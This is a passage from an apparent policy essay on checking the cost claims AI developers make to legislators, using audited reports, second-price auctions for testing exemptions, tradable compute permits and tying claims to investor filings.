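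Audited cost reports would make companies easier to compare. Each report should name its baseline, separate one-off costs from running costs, and have a separate line for spending that serves both safety and product quality. The totals should match the company's accounts. An auditor can confirm that a company spent $10 million on testing, but not how much more customers would have bought if the product hadn't been delayed. The report should therefore list estimated lost sales separately from actual spending and explain how the company made the estimates.

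### Making false claims expensive

Even with good records, only the developer knows how much it expects to lose. A government can find out more by making the amount each developer pays depend on the loss it claims.

Suppose a law requires four developers to wait 90 days before a release, and the government auctions one exemption. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Waiting would cost the four developers $1.35 billion, $900 million, $600 million and $300 million. If they all bid these amounts, the first developer wins, pays $900 million and is $450 million better off than if it had waited.

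Suppose the fourth developer has told legislators that waiting would cost it $17 billion, and bids that much to be consistent. It wins, but it has to pay $1.35 billion to avoid a loss of $300 million, so its false claim costs it $1.05 billion. A developer can also lose by bidding too little. If the first developer bids $800 million, it loses the exemption to the second developer and gives up the $450 million gain.

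Tradable permits work in a similar way. A government could limit the total computing power that developers use to train frontier models, issue permits for that amount and let companies trade them. If a developer says a permit is worth $10 million to it but sells one for $2 million, its claim is hard to believe. The market price would show roughly what developers lose by giving up one more unit of training.

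Both schemes measure private cost, so the auction bids would include the value of sales the winner expects to take from the three rivals that have to wait. With so few frontier developers, one might also buy permits just to hold the others back, which would push the price up further.

Permits would suit a limit on total computing power better than a testing requirement. In the sulphur dioxide programme, the government could let power plants decide among themselves which of them would cut emissions. But one badly tested AI model could cause a catastrophe however carefully other developers test theirs, so no company should be able to buy an exemption from testing.

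A simpler scheme would require a listed company to repeat any cost figure it gives legislators in its investor filings. A company that claimed a $17 billion loss at a hearing would then risk a fall in its share price, and investors could sue if the figure was misleading. Companies could avoid the rule by speaking only of "great cost", so legislators would have to disregard any cost claim without a figure.
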